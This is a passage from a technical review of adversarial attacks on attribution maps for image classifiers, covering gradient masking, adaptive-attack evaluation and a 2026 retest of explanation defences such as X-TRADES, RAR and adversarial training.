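Vision transformers offer another kind of attribution map. Each layer calculates how much weight each image patch gives to every other patch, and users often display these attention weights as a heat map. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a larger weight on one patch leaves less for the rest.

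Mehrpanah and colleagues relate the robustness of attention maps to entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is spread. An attacker can change the map only slightly if a layer must spread its attention almost evenly, but may be able to move all the attention from one patch to another if the layer can concentrate it. A high learning rate steadies gradient maps, but it can make attention maps easier to change because it tends to enlarge the weights that determine attention, which allows more concentrated maps. The paper's proof only gives an upper limit on how far an attention map could move, so a concentrated map is not necessarily easy to attack. Forcing attention to be even is not a good remedy, because the map would then highlight every patch equally and not explain anything.

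They tested this on Imagenette with several ways of turning attention into a map. Raw attention uses the last layer, while rollout and flow trace attention through all the layers. The table gives sensitivities under a 50-round attack. The "unnormalised" transformers replace softmax with a function that does not force the weights to add up to 1.

| Map | Softmax: ordinary | Softmax: high learning rate | Unnormalised: ordinary | Unnormalised: high learning rate |
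|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the high learning rate made rollout and flow maps two to three times as sensitive, even though it made gradient maps of the same kind of model more robust. The penalty on the input gradient also raised the sensitivity of rollout, from 0.12 to 0.30. Adversarial training instead slightly reduced the sensitivity of several attention maps.

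Transfer does sometimes succeed. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of raw softmax attention in a small transformer from 0.91 to 0.00. The average entropy hardly changed, so entropy alone can't explain the drop.

Removing softmax restored some of the benefit but did not produce the most robust maps. Raw attention in the unnormalised transformer improved from 0.47 to 0.33, still more than twice the ordinary softmax model's 0.14. Of the five replacement functions Mehrpanah and colleagues tried, only GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, produced the improvement. They describe the unnormalised transformer as a way to test their explanation and do not recommend it as a defence.

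## Why surviving a fixed attack does not establish robustness

On Imagenette, an attack exposed a difference between two training methods that had looked equally good under random noise. A longer search might widen that difference or reverse the methods' ranking. An attack gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, whereas a claim of robustness is about the maximum damage.

### Overfitting a testbed

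Suppose a test uses an attack *a*, which turns each image *x* into a perturbed image *a(x)*. The average damage to the attribution maps is

$$M=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(h(x),h(a(x))\big)\Big]$$

A claim of robustness covers many more perturbations than the ones this attack happens to produce. Let *C(x)* be all the perturbed images that the claim covers, such as every image within a budget of 8/255 that has the same predicted class. The worst-case damage is

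$$W=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)}D\big(h(x),h(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

A model *overfits the testbed* to the extent that *W* exceeds *M*. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues defined the same gap for attacks on predictions in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), and called it the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

*W* can't be smaller than *M*, because *a(x)* is one of the images in *C(x)*. The error therefore always makes a model look more robust than it is. A larger test set brings measured accuracy closer to its true value, but it does not remove this error, because running a weak attack on more images does not make it stronger.

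A model with a small gap is not necessarily robust. If *M* is 0.60 and *W* is 0.65, the maps are fragile and the test shows it. A large gap also does not prove that training caused it. On the undefended models of Hahnemann and colleagues, a poor choice of attack left a gap of about 77 percentage points in the fooling rate. A researcher who attributes the gap to training would have to show that it was wider after training than before.

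The measured damage can differ from the harm to users for three reasons. The attack may miss perturbations that exist within the limits of the test. The real attack may fall outside those limits, for example because it has a larger budget or a different goal. And the score *D* may not measure what users need. Let *W_N* be the worst case within the limits of the test, and *H* the worst-case harm to users on the same scale as *D*. Then

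$$H-M=\underbrace{(W_N-M)}_{\text{missed perturbations}}+\underbrace{(W-W_N)}_{\text{untested attacks}}+\underbrace{(H-W)}_{\text{unsuitable score}}$$

If *M* is 0.05, *W_N* is 0.20, *W* is 0.45 and *H* is 0.60, for example, the three terms are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15. A better search can eliminate only the first. The last term can be negative if *D* counts harmless changes as damage, as Kamath and colleagues argue top-*k* overlap does.

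### The premises of the overfitting argument

The argument that attribution defences overfit their tests has four premises:

1. Researchers train or tune a defence to reduce the damage from a particular attack.
2. A model can withstand that attack while harmful perturbations remain.
3. Training is at least as likely to produce such a model as a truly robust one.
4. The test attack is too similar to the training attack to tell the two kinds of model apart.

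To conclude that a good score does not establish robustness, it is enough to show that models can pass the test without being robust. This does not require the premise about what training is likely to produce. That premise is the hardest of the four to defend, but it is essential for the stronger conclusion that the published defences mostly don't work.

The premise about training and tuning is only partly true of the methods described so far, because the smoothing methods use no attack in training. But testing them still required choosing a test setup. Tang and colleagues trained, attacked and scored only softplus models, so their results do not show how well ATEX would protect a ReLU network.

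The papers on the five attack-based regularisers report no tests with their exact training attacks, but their tests all rely on the same top-*k* attack. If that attack is weak, all five results are too optimistic, and their agreement is no reassurance. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking whether the test would detect harmful inputs if the model had any, which is often easier to answer than whether the model has any.

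### A perturbation that a gradient attack misses

*Gradient masking* is a condition in which gradient-based attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative, although harmful perturbations still exist. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to produce it in an attribution:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$$

The gradient map here is a single number, the slope. It is +1 at *x* = 0.01 and −1 at *x* = −0.01, but the output is 0.01 at both points. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can therefore reverse the map without changing the output.

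To lower the slope, a gradient attack follows the slope's derivative with respect to *x*. But the slope is constant on each side of zero, so this derivative is zero at both 0.01 and −0.01, and the attack never takes a step. If *D* is the absolute difference between slopes, the measured damage *M* is 0 and the worst case *W* is 2.

The curvature is still there, concentrated at the kink. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the second derivative of a ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. The function |*x*| has two such spikes at zero, and their total area of 2 equals the jump in slope from −1 to +1. A Hessian penalty computed at *x* = 0.01 would also be zero, so it would not shrink the jump.

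In this example, guessing works better than following the gradient. The attacker can move the input anywhere between −0.01 and 0.03, and a quarter of that range is below zero, so ten random guesses have a 94% chance of reversing the map at least once. Guessing is much less effective on inputs with thousands of pixels, where harmful perturbations may fill only a tiny fraction of the permitted space.

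The result also depends on the score. Software that drops the signs of a gradient map would show 1 both before and after the attack, so no distance measure could detect the reversal.

### Restoring a useful gradient

The usual remedy is to smooth the activations during the attack, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with softplus. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues used the same substitute and tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes a close variant that smooths only the gradient of the ReLU. With softplus in place of both ReLUs, the slope of the toy network becomes

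$$f_\beta'(x)=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta x}{2}\Big)$$

With *β* = 100, the slope at *x* = 0.01 is 0.46 and its derivative is about 39. Because the derivative is positive, the attacker can lower the slope by reducing *x*. Four steps of 0.005 bring the input to −0.01, where the original network's slope is −1.

A *β* that is too large or too small can make a fragile model look robust. With *β* = 10,000, the derivative at 0.01 is so small that a computer will normally round it to zero, and the attack fails as before. With *β* = 1, the smoothed slope at 0.01 is 0.005 instead of 1. The attack still moves in the right direction in this example, but in a deep network it would be searching a function that barely resembles the real one, and the perturbations it found might not work on the original.

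The other remedy is to compute the map from the log-probability of the class, as Mehrpanah and colleagues do, so that softmax supplies a non-zero second derivative. But that derivative can still send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose one class has the score |*x*| and the other always scores 0. At *x* = 0.01, the slope of the first class's log-probability is 0.4975, and the derivative of that slope is about −0.25. An attacker who follows this derivative to lower the slope will increase *x*. Moving to the limit of 0.03 lowers the slope only to 0.4925, whereas moving to −0.01 would lower it to −0.4975. The gradient points away from the kink because softmax adds curvature everywhere except where the ReLUs bend. A one-input example can't show how often this happens in real networks, but an evaluator could guard against it by running both kinds of attack and keeping the more damaging result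 for each image.

### The record of broken prediction defences

Researchers who defend predictions encountered gradient masking years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers who know the whole model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some included a non-differentiable step, others added randomness, and others ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks circumvented six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially. The remaining two were forms of adversarial training. The better-known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and the new attacks did not contradict the claims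 made for it.

They also listed warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.
- An attack that lacks access to the gradients does more damage than one that has it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- Increasing the budget does not increase the damage.

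The toy network shows several of these signs. Random guessing works better than the gradient attack, which fails at every budget.

These signs do not catch every case. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined single-step adversarial training and large random starts with label smoothing, which trains a model to be less than fully confident in the correct class. As they increased the smoothing, accuracy under a 20-round PGD attack rose from 0% to about 75%, but the models were not actually robust. They report that published defences with heavy label smoothing generally pass the checks listed above.

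In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise that a defence should come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, no experiment could refute the claim that the defence is robust. The evaluator should then assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and design an *adaptive attack*, one developed or tuned for that defence after its design is fixed. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them on older defences. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

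Random testing is a poor substitute for deliberately searching for failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using well-known techniques. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

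They found that if an attack's objective does not track success, even a perfect search for its maximum may fail. Hahnemann and colleagues' weaker attack had a similar flaw, since its objective could keep rising without improving the forged map.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas, and dropped those they expected to fail for the same reason as another. All thirteen failed, but because of how they were chosen, this is not an estimate of how often defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues did not select by outcome, though, and they reported every defence they had chosen.

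### Evaluation practice since 2025

Adaptive attacks have defeated more than 50 defences published at leading conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Researchers responded with public leaderboards that test every model the same way and exclude defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those with random or non-differentiable parts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues still describe robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved in *Position* (2025), and criticise many evaluations for lacking rigour.

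The attacks need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that has compared 102 attacks on predictions, using nine networks and two image datasets. It gives every attack the same number of queries and records the best perturbation each one finds, even if it isn't the last. For each model, it plots accuracy against the perturbation budget for each attack, then combines the most damaging results from all the attacks into a single curve. An attack's "optimality" is 100% if its curve matches the combined one.

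APGD, a well-known attack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of objective. A researcher could therefore report using a strong attack but have run a weak implementation of it. Even an optimality of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better, so the model's true worst case may be worse than the benchmark shows.

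Another safeguard is to combine attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack, now a common standard for testing the robustness of predictions, runs several gradient-based and gradient-free attacks without manual tuning. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) argues for testing several families of attacks together on models that detect cyberattacks. Many of these models consist of decision trees, whose outputs stay constant over regions of the input space and then jump. They have no useful gradient, and an attack that estimates one from small changes in the input will often measure no change in the output.

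### Whether training on one strong attack generalises

The main reply to the overfitting argument is that, if the training attack is strong enough, becoming robust may be the only easy way for a model to withstand it. Experiments on the robustness of predictions support this.

FGSM, the standard single-step attack, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction given by the gradient at the original image. Adversarial training with FGSM takes much less compute than training with a multi-step attack, but it can cause *catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under a 10-round PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a single pass through the training data). The model still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the training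 loss did not reveal the collapse.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared models like these on CIFAR-10. The table gives their accuracy on clean images and under four attacks with a budget of 8/255. The gradient-free attack estimates useful directions from the model's outputs.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 25 rounds | Gradient-free | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
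| FGSM, budget 8/255, after collapse | 78% | 73% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| FGSM, budget 16/255 | 71% | 77% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 66% | 35% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 87% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67% | 39% |

The model trained with FGSM at the larger budget classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, presumably because the perturbation had become a clue to the correct class. Gomes found that the loss of such models rises steeply next to the original image and then quickly falls, so a single step in the direction of the rise overshoots the peak and lands where the loss is low.

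That trick doesn't work when a model is trained with PGD, because PGD takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The PGD-trained model's accuracy was only two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues found much the same when they attacked a PGD-trained model with a gradient-free search, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Naseer and colleagues also found that the false robustness from label smoothing shrank considerably when training used a 10-round attack.

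These results count against the premise that training tends to produce a model that merely evades the attack. Whether it does can depend on small changes to the training attack. *SORA* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a random start to FGSM was enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Adversarial training with PGD remains the standard for defending predictions, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) counts it among the most reliable defences.

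Two attacks can give similar results and both overestimate a model's robustness. PGD and the gradient-free attack both put Feature Scatter's accuracy at about 67%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39%. Gomes argues that masking is a matter of degree, much like ordinary overfitting. Feature Scatter fits this description, since it kept some real robustness but far less than the PGD result implied.

An attack that is strong enough for predictions may be too weak for attribution maps. Some of the attribution regularisers used fewer than ten rounds of search in training, but Hahnemann and colleagues' forged maps kept improving for about 200 rounds. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model will not resist strong attacks if its training attack often fails to find harmful inputs. They also found that several defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it. Even so, in Hahnemann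 and colleagues' retest, much of the robustness carried over to attacks the defender had not anticipated.

### Attacks and needs outside the test

Even a perfect search finds only attacks that the test allows. Defeating a defence with a dual attack or a larger budget does not disprove the claim that it withstands prediction-preserving attacks at a budget of 8/255. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to attack a defence within its stated threat model. Readers go wrong when they take a narrow result as evidence for a broad claim, such as that the model's explanations are trustworthy.

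Attackers have more options against attributions than against predictions. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 explanation methods, and an attacker can choose almost any image as the target map. Some attacks also work quite differently from the usual gradient search. The one in *eXIAA* (2025) needs no access to the model's weights and alters an image in a single step, using the explanation of another image from a competing class.

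Such an attack does not necessarily reveal a new kind of weakness. Its perturbations may fall outside the limits of the test, in which case the test did not cover them. If they fall within those limits, a thorough search with full access to the model should already have found something at least as harmful, so an attack that does more harm than the search found would mean that the search was poor.

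Surviving an attack designed for another model does not establish robustness either. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, perturbations designed for one pair of classifier and explanation method worked better on a separately trained pair than perturbations from two older attacks. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack using a substitute model. However, the two pairs were closely related, so the result does not show that an attacker could succeed knowing nothing about the target.

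Finally, a test may search well for attacks and cover the right kinds but measure the wrong property. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that keeping an attribution map stable under attack does not guarantee that the model uses the right features. A successful explanation-preserving attack would score well on stability.

### How far the comparison with predictions holds

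Attacks on predictions and attacks on attributions both search for harmful inputs without a guarantee of finding the worst one, and a weak search makes a model look robust. The advice to use adaptive attacks, several restarts and more than one search method therefore applies to attributions too, as do most of the warning signs of masking. The check with an unlimited budget needs adjusting when the attacker must keep the predicted class the same. This attacker could still replace the image with any other image of that class, so the attacked map should end up at least as far from the original map as the map of an unrelated image of the same class.

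Attributions are in some ways harder to test than predictions. An attack on a gradient map needs second derivatives, which an ordinary ReLU network masks even without a defence, whereas the gradients used to attack predictions usually work until a defence disrupts them. An attack on predictions succeeds when the network predicts the wrong class, but an attack on a map requires the tester to choose a distance measure, often a threshold, and a weight that balances changing the map against preserving the prediction. A poor choice of any of these can hide a weakness.

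The record of broken prediction defences is a good reason to retest attribution regularisers with adaptive attacks, but a much weaker reason to expect them to fail. Most of the defences broken in Athalye and colleagues' study changed how the model processes its input, by adding randomness or steps without a derivative. Attribution regularisers leave an ordinary network with different weights and sometimes different activation functions. Many of them also build on adversarial training, the approach that survived that study.

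## Retests with stronger and unanticipated attacks

In 2026, Hahnemann and colleagues retested attribution defences with attacks they tuned separately for each defended model. Ordinary adversarial training, which does not use attribution maps, protected Grad-CAM maps against every explanation attack that aimed to change them. Several methods that train on attacked maps failed against the same attack they had trained on.

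### Design of the 2026 retest

The researchers started with three undefended ResNet20 networks, which averaged 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They continued training each network with one of nine defences, then attacked its Grad-CAM maps.

- **Ordinary adversarial training:** PGD-AT (the standard version), TRADES and MART. MART resembles TRADES but gives more weight to images whose correct class gets a low probability.
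- **Training on explanation attacks:** X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART extend those three methods with penalties on the map. RAR adapts the Robust Attribution Regularization of Chen and colleagues.
- **Training on random perturbations:** ATEX and CRC.

X-PGD-AT is the Grad-CAM counterpart of Ivankay and colleagues' AdvAAT, part of their FAR framework. Writing *h₀* for the map of the network before defensive training and *x̃* for the attacked image, three of the training losses are

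$$\begin{aligned}
\text{X-PGD-AT:}\quad & \ell(\tilde{x},y)+\lambda\,D\big(h(\tilde{x}),h_0(x)\big)\\
\text{RAR:}\quad & \ell(\tilde{x},y)+\lambda\,D\big(h(\tilde{x}),h(x)\big)\\
\text{X-TRADES:}\quad & \ell_{\text{TRADES}}+\lambda_1 D\big(h(x),h_0(x)\big)+\lambda_2 D\big(h(\tilde{x}),h(x)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

*D* is the mean squared error. RAR here penalises the distance between two Grad-CAM maps, whereas the original penalised the absolute Integrated Gradients of the change in loss. The retest therefore evaluates the ideas behind the earlier methods, adapted to another attribution method, rather than the models from the original papers.

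The researchers used six attacks, all with a budget of 8/255. One was an ordinary attack on the prediction, and another was an explanation-preserving attack. The other four were targeted and untargeted versions of the prediction-preserving and dual attacks, with a square as the target map in the targeted versions. For RAR and the three X methods, they trained separate models against each attack.

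Explanation attacks ran for 200 rounds in training and 500 in testing. Before each test, the researchers tried 100 combinations of step size and weighting on the model being tested and kept the best. They chose these settings using 2,000 of the test images, which slightly favours the attacker and so makes the test stricter. The evaluation covered 435 models.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a dissertation, includes the same experiments and reports the same results. Noppel also points out that the earlier papers by Chen, Singh, Ivankay and Sarkar and their colleagues measured accuracy under one attack and changes in the map under another, whereas the retest measures both on the same perturbed images. A later version of the working paper by Hahnemann and colleagues corrects errors in the attack formulas without changing the main findings.

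### How much the attack's objective mattered

Besides the two ways of producing a wrong class described earlier, the researchers tried pushing the image towards a wrong class picked at random. They tuned each version for 1,000 rounds on the undefended networks.

| Attack | Measure | Away from correct class | Towards random wrong class | Towards likeliest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual, square | Accuracy | 12.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
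| | Fooling rate | 22.6% | 97.6% | 99.3% |
| Dual, untargeted | Accuracy | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| | Change in map | 0.215 | 0.345 | 0.339 |
| Explanation-preserving | Accuracy | 62.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| | Change in map | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The change in map is the mean squared error between the maps before and after the attack. An explanation-preserving attacker wants it low.

The first objective, pushing the image away from its correct class, fails because its loss has no upper limit. If the probability of the correct class falls from 1% to 0.01%, the loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2, even though the prediction was already wrong. The mean squared error between two maps with scores from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, so the map has little influence on the search. If the objective instead pushes the image towards a wrong class, the loss levels off. It falls by only 0.01 when the probability of that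 class rises from 99% to 99.99%, so the map term dominates the search.

An undefended network tested with a weak version of the explanation-preserving attack can look more robust than the best defended network tested with a stronger version. The undefended networks kept 62.8% accuracy under the attack's first objective, while no defended model in the main comparison kept more than 38.2% under the third.

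### Results by the attacker's goal

The table gives the main results, averaged over three networks. For RAR and the X methods, each column shows the models trained on that column's attack, so the defender anticipated the attack correctly. The other defences use the same models in every column.

| Defence | Explanation-preserving: accuracy | Prediction-preserving, square: fooling rate | Prediction-preserving, untargeted: change in map | Dual, square: fooling rate | Dual, untargeted: change in map |
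|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.329 | 99.8% | 0.337 |
| PGD-AT | 35.0% | 0.3% | 0.021 | 0.1% | 0.023 |
| TRADES | 31.2% | 0.3% | 0.023 | 0.0% | 0.029 |
| MART | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.1% | 0.021 |
| X-PGD-AT | 36.7% | 99.9% | 0.303 | 0.5% | 0.042 |
| RAR | 34.3% | 98.3% | 0.294 | 0.0% | 0.033 |
| X-TRADES | 31.8% | 0.2% | 0.037 | 0.0% | 0.018 |
| X-MART | 38.2% | 69.2% | 0.098 | 0.0% | 0.019 |
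| ATEX | 2.6% | 30.8% | 0.098 | 22.2% | 0.098 |
| CRC | 1.3% | 38.4% | 0.175 | 31.1% | 0.219 |

The contrast is sharpest under the prediction-preserving attack with a square as its target. The three forms of ordinary adversarial training had fooling rates of 0.1% to 0.3%, which Hahnemann and colleagues round to 0%. X-PGD-AT and RAR were trained on this attack but did about as badly as no defence. X-TRADES was also trained on it and resisted it almost completely.

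The untargeted version gave similar results, and the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of score. The Pearson correlation between attacked and original maps was −0.47 for the undefended networks, 0.86 to 0.89 with ordinary adversarial training, 0.80 with X-TRADES, −0.40 with RAR and −0.45 with X-PGD-AT.

For comparison, a separate experiment in Noppel's dissertation found an average squared difference of 0.067 between the maps of randomly paired images on undefended networks of the same kind. The untargeted attacks changed the maps of undefended networks by about five times that much. They changed the maps of ordinary adversarially trained models by 0.017 to 0.029 on average, less than half the difference between random pairs. The standard deviations for these models are about as large as the averages, though, so some maps may have changed much more.

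Under dual attacks, all four methods that train on explanation attacks worked. X-TRADES and X-MART kept their maps slightly steadier than ordinary adversarial training did. The study's main finding, that ordinary adversarial training works better than specialised defences, therefore overstates the difference for this kind of attack. The specialised models were less accurate, however, scoring 26% to 30% under the dual attack with a square, compared with 32% to 38% for ordinary adversarial training.

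All these accuracies are low. MART did best under the dual attack with a square, but it misclassified 62% of the attacked images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. The attacker could not forge the map but could often change the prediction. A user would then see a wrong class with a map close to the usual one, which is the goal of an explanation-preserving attack. Under attacks that pursued this goal directly, the models from the seven adversarial training methods misclassified 62% to 69% of images, while their maps changed by 0.009 to 0.019. ATEX and CRC models misclassified more than 97%.

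The same results show that one of the attacks in the retest was weak. PGD-AT kept 45.5% accuracy under the ordinary attack on predictions but only 35.0% under the explanation-preserving attack, which has the same budget and must also keep the map from changing. Every image that the model misclassifies under the second attack is also a success for an attacker who ignores the map, so 45.5% overestimates the model's robustness. TRADES and MART show gaps of 10 and 11 points. The likely reason is that the researchers used the stronger objective only for attacks that involve the map.

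### Failed training and overfitting

A model that overfits an attack resists that attack but not others. X-PGD-AT and RAR did not resist even the prediction-preserving attack they were trained on, so they failed because training did not achieve its aim, not because they overfit.

X-PGD-AT's penalty measures the distance between the attacked map and the original network's map of the clean image. Training reduced this distance by only 10% under the test attack with a square, from 0.163 to 0.146, and from 0.329 to 0.257 under the untargeted attack. RAR's penalty, the distance between the defended model's own clean and attacked maps, fell by half under the square attack, from 0.163 to 0.079. The attacked maps still showed the square in 98.3% of cases, partly because training had also altered the maps of clean images.

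This argument has a small gap because the study does not report results against the exact training attack, which ran for 200 rounds, while the test attack ran for 500. The models might have learned to resist only the shorter attack, like the FGSM-trained classifiers that collapse under a longer search. This seems unlikely, because the forged maps on undefended networks had nearly stopped improving by 200 rounds, but a test at 200 rounds would show whether it happened.

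Hahnemann and colleagues write that they found satisfactory training settings against prediction-preserving attacks only for X-TRADES. For X-PGD-AT and RAR, they tried 30 settings for three epochs each, then trained the most promising ones for another three. They ran 60 trials for X-TRADES and X-MART, which have more hyperparameters. A longer search or longer training might have made the failed methods work, so the results do not prove that their losses are useless.

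The training schedules also favoured ordinary adversarial training. The X methods used batches of 1,000 images, while the ordinary methods used batches of 128 and so got nearly eight times as many weight updates per epoch. But this difference alone cannot explain the failures, since the same X methods worked when they trained on dual attacks.

### Transfer between attack goals

A defender rarely knows which goal an attacker will have. To measure the effect of a wrong guess, Hahnemann and colleagues tested every model against the attacks it had not trained on. The table gives the fooling rate under the prediction-preserving attack with a square.

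| Attack used in training | X-PGD-AT | RAR | X-TRADES | X-MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Explanation-preserving | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Prediction-preserving, square | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.2% | 69.2% |
| Prediction-preserving, untargeted | 99.2% | 98.6% | 2.9% | 32.5% |
| Dual, square | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dual, untargeted | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

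For three of the four methods, the model trained on the attack used in the test had the worst result or nearly the worst. If overfitting to the anticipated attack were the main problem, that model should have done best.

All 16 models in the table that trained on attacks designed to change the prediction had fooling rates of 1.6% or less. Of the eight that trained on attacks that preserve the prediction, only the two X-TRADES models came close to that. A prediction-preserving attack pushes the image towards its correct class, so it produces training images that are easy to classify. The model therefore isn't trained on images altered to mislead it, and training on such images seems to be what protects the attribution map.

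Another pair of results fits this explanation. When trained on the prediction-only attack, X-PGD-AT and RAR had almost the same accuracy. Both scored 69.6% on clean images, and under attack X-PGD-AT scored 41.0% and RAR 40.9%. Yet X-PGD-AT's map penalty had four times the weight of RAR's and compared the attacked map with a different reference. The penalties apparently had little effect compared with the classification loss.

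Models trained on prediction-preserving attacks were also vulnerable to attacks that change their predictions. Under the explanation-preserving attack, these models' accuracy was 0.3% or lower for X-PGD-AT and RAR, about 14% for X-MART, and 3% or 15% for X-TRADES, depending on whether the training attack had a target.

The X-TRADES model trained on the prediction-preserving attack with a square came closest to overfitting in the study. That attack changed its map by an average of 0.011, compared with 0.040 for the untargeted prediction-preserving attack and 0.068 for the untargeted dual attack. Some increase is natural, because untargeted attacks are designed to cause the largest change. But for the X-TRADES model trained on the dual attack with a square, the corresponding figures were only 0.008, 0.020 and 0.020. The first model's robustness was therefore partly specific to its training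 attack.

Even the X-TRADES model retained much of its protection. The untargeted dual attack changed the undefended model's map by 0.337, about five times as much as it changed the X-TRADES model's map, and the dual attack with a square fooled the X-TRADES model in only 0.1% of cases. Hahnemann and colleagues describe the X-TRADES model as not robust to the untargeted dual attack, which is fair by comparison with their other models.

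Ordinary adversarial training provides the strongest evidence against explaining robust attributions simply as overfitting to the test attack. Models trained with PGD-AT, TRADES or MART resisted a 500-round attack on Grad-CAM maps. Their weights could not have adapted to that attack, because their training used only seven-round attacks on the prediction and none on the maps.

The study does not establish why this works. One possibility is that training a model to keep its predicted class under perturbation may also steady the activations in the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses along with the gradients of the layers after it. This would not necessarily protect plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, which are computed through the whole network. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Integrated Gradients, their regulariser IG-SUM-NORM kept a higher top-*k* overlap than ordinary adversarial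 training.

### Transfer between target maps

The attacker can also choose a target map that the defender did not expect. To test this, the researchers trained some models on dual attacks that forced the left half of the map to light up, and others on attacks that forced the right half to light up. They then attacked each model with both targets. The fooling rate was at most 1.0% in every combination. They conclude that robustness extends even to maximally different target maps.

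The two targets are mirror images, which makes the test easier than it looks, even though they differ at every pixel. The original networks had trained on randomly mirrored photographs. If a network treats a photograph and its mirror image alike, forcing the photograph's map to the left is the same problem as forcing the mirror image's map to the right, so training against one target also covers the other. A harder test would be to train against the left-half target and attack with an unrelated shape.

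The attacks with these targets may also have been weaker. They left the models with 49% to 57% accuracy, compared with 26% to 30% for the same four methods under the dual attack with a square. Each group of models had trained on its own target, so training could also explain the difference.

The transfer between goals is better evidence that a defender does not need to guess the target. Most models trained only on untargeted attacks, or on attacks that ignored the map, still resisted the square, even though they had no target map to learn from. The exceptions were the models trained on prediction-preserving attacks.

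### Accuracy and computing cost

Every defence lowered accuracy on clean images. Hahnemann and colleagues put the loss at 5 to 22 percentage points, though their detailed results range from just under 4 to 22. For RAR and the X methods, the table shows the models trained on the dual attack with a square. Times are for one epoch on a machine with two graphics cards, and the last column is the time per epoch multiplied by the stated number of epochs.

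| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | – | – | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 91 | 10 | 15 minutes |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 96 | 10 | 16 minutes |
| MART | 74.6% | 95 | 10 | 16 minutes |
| X-PGD-AT | 77.8% | 607 | 6 to 10 | 1 to 1.7 hours |
| RAR | 82.1% | 612 | 6 to 10 | 1 to 1.7 hours |
| X-TRADES | 81.4% | 589 | 6 to 10 | 1 to 1.6 hours |
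| X-MART | 80.4% | 606 | 6 to 10 | 1 to 1.7 hours |
| CRC | 77.2% | 120 | 200 | 7 hours |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 757 | 200 | 42 hours |

(The paper's main text implies six epochs for RAR and the X methods, while its appendix gives ten.)

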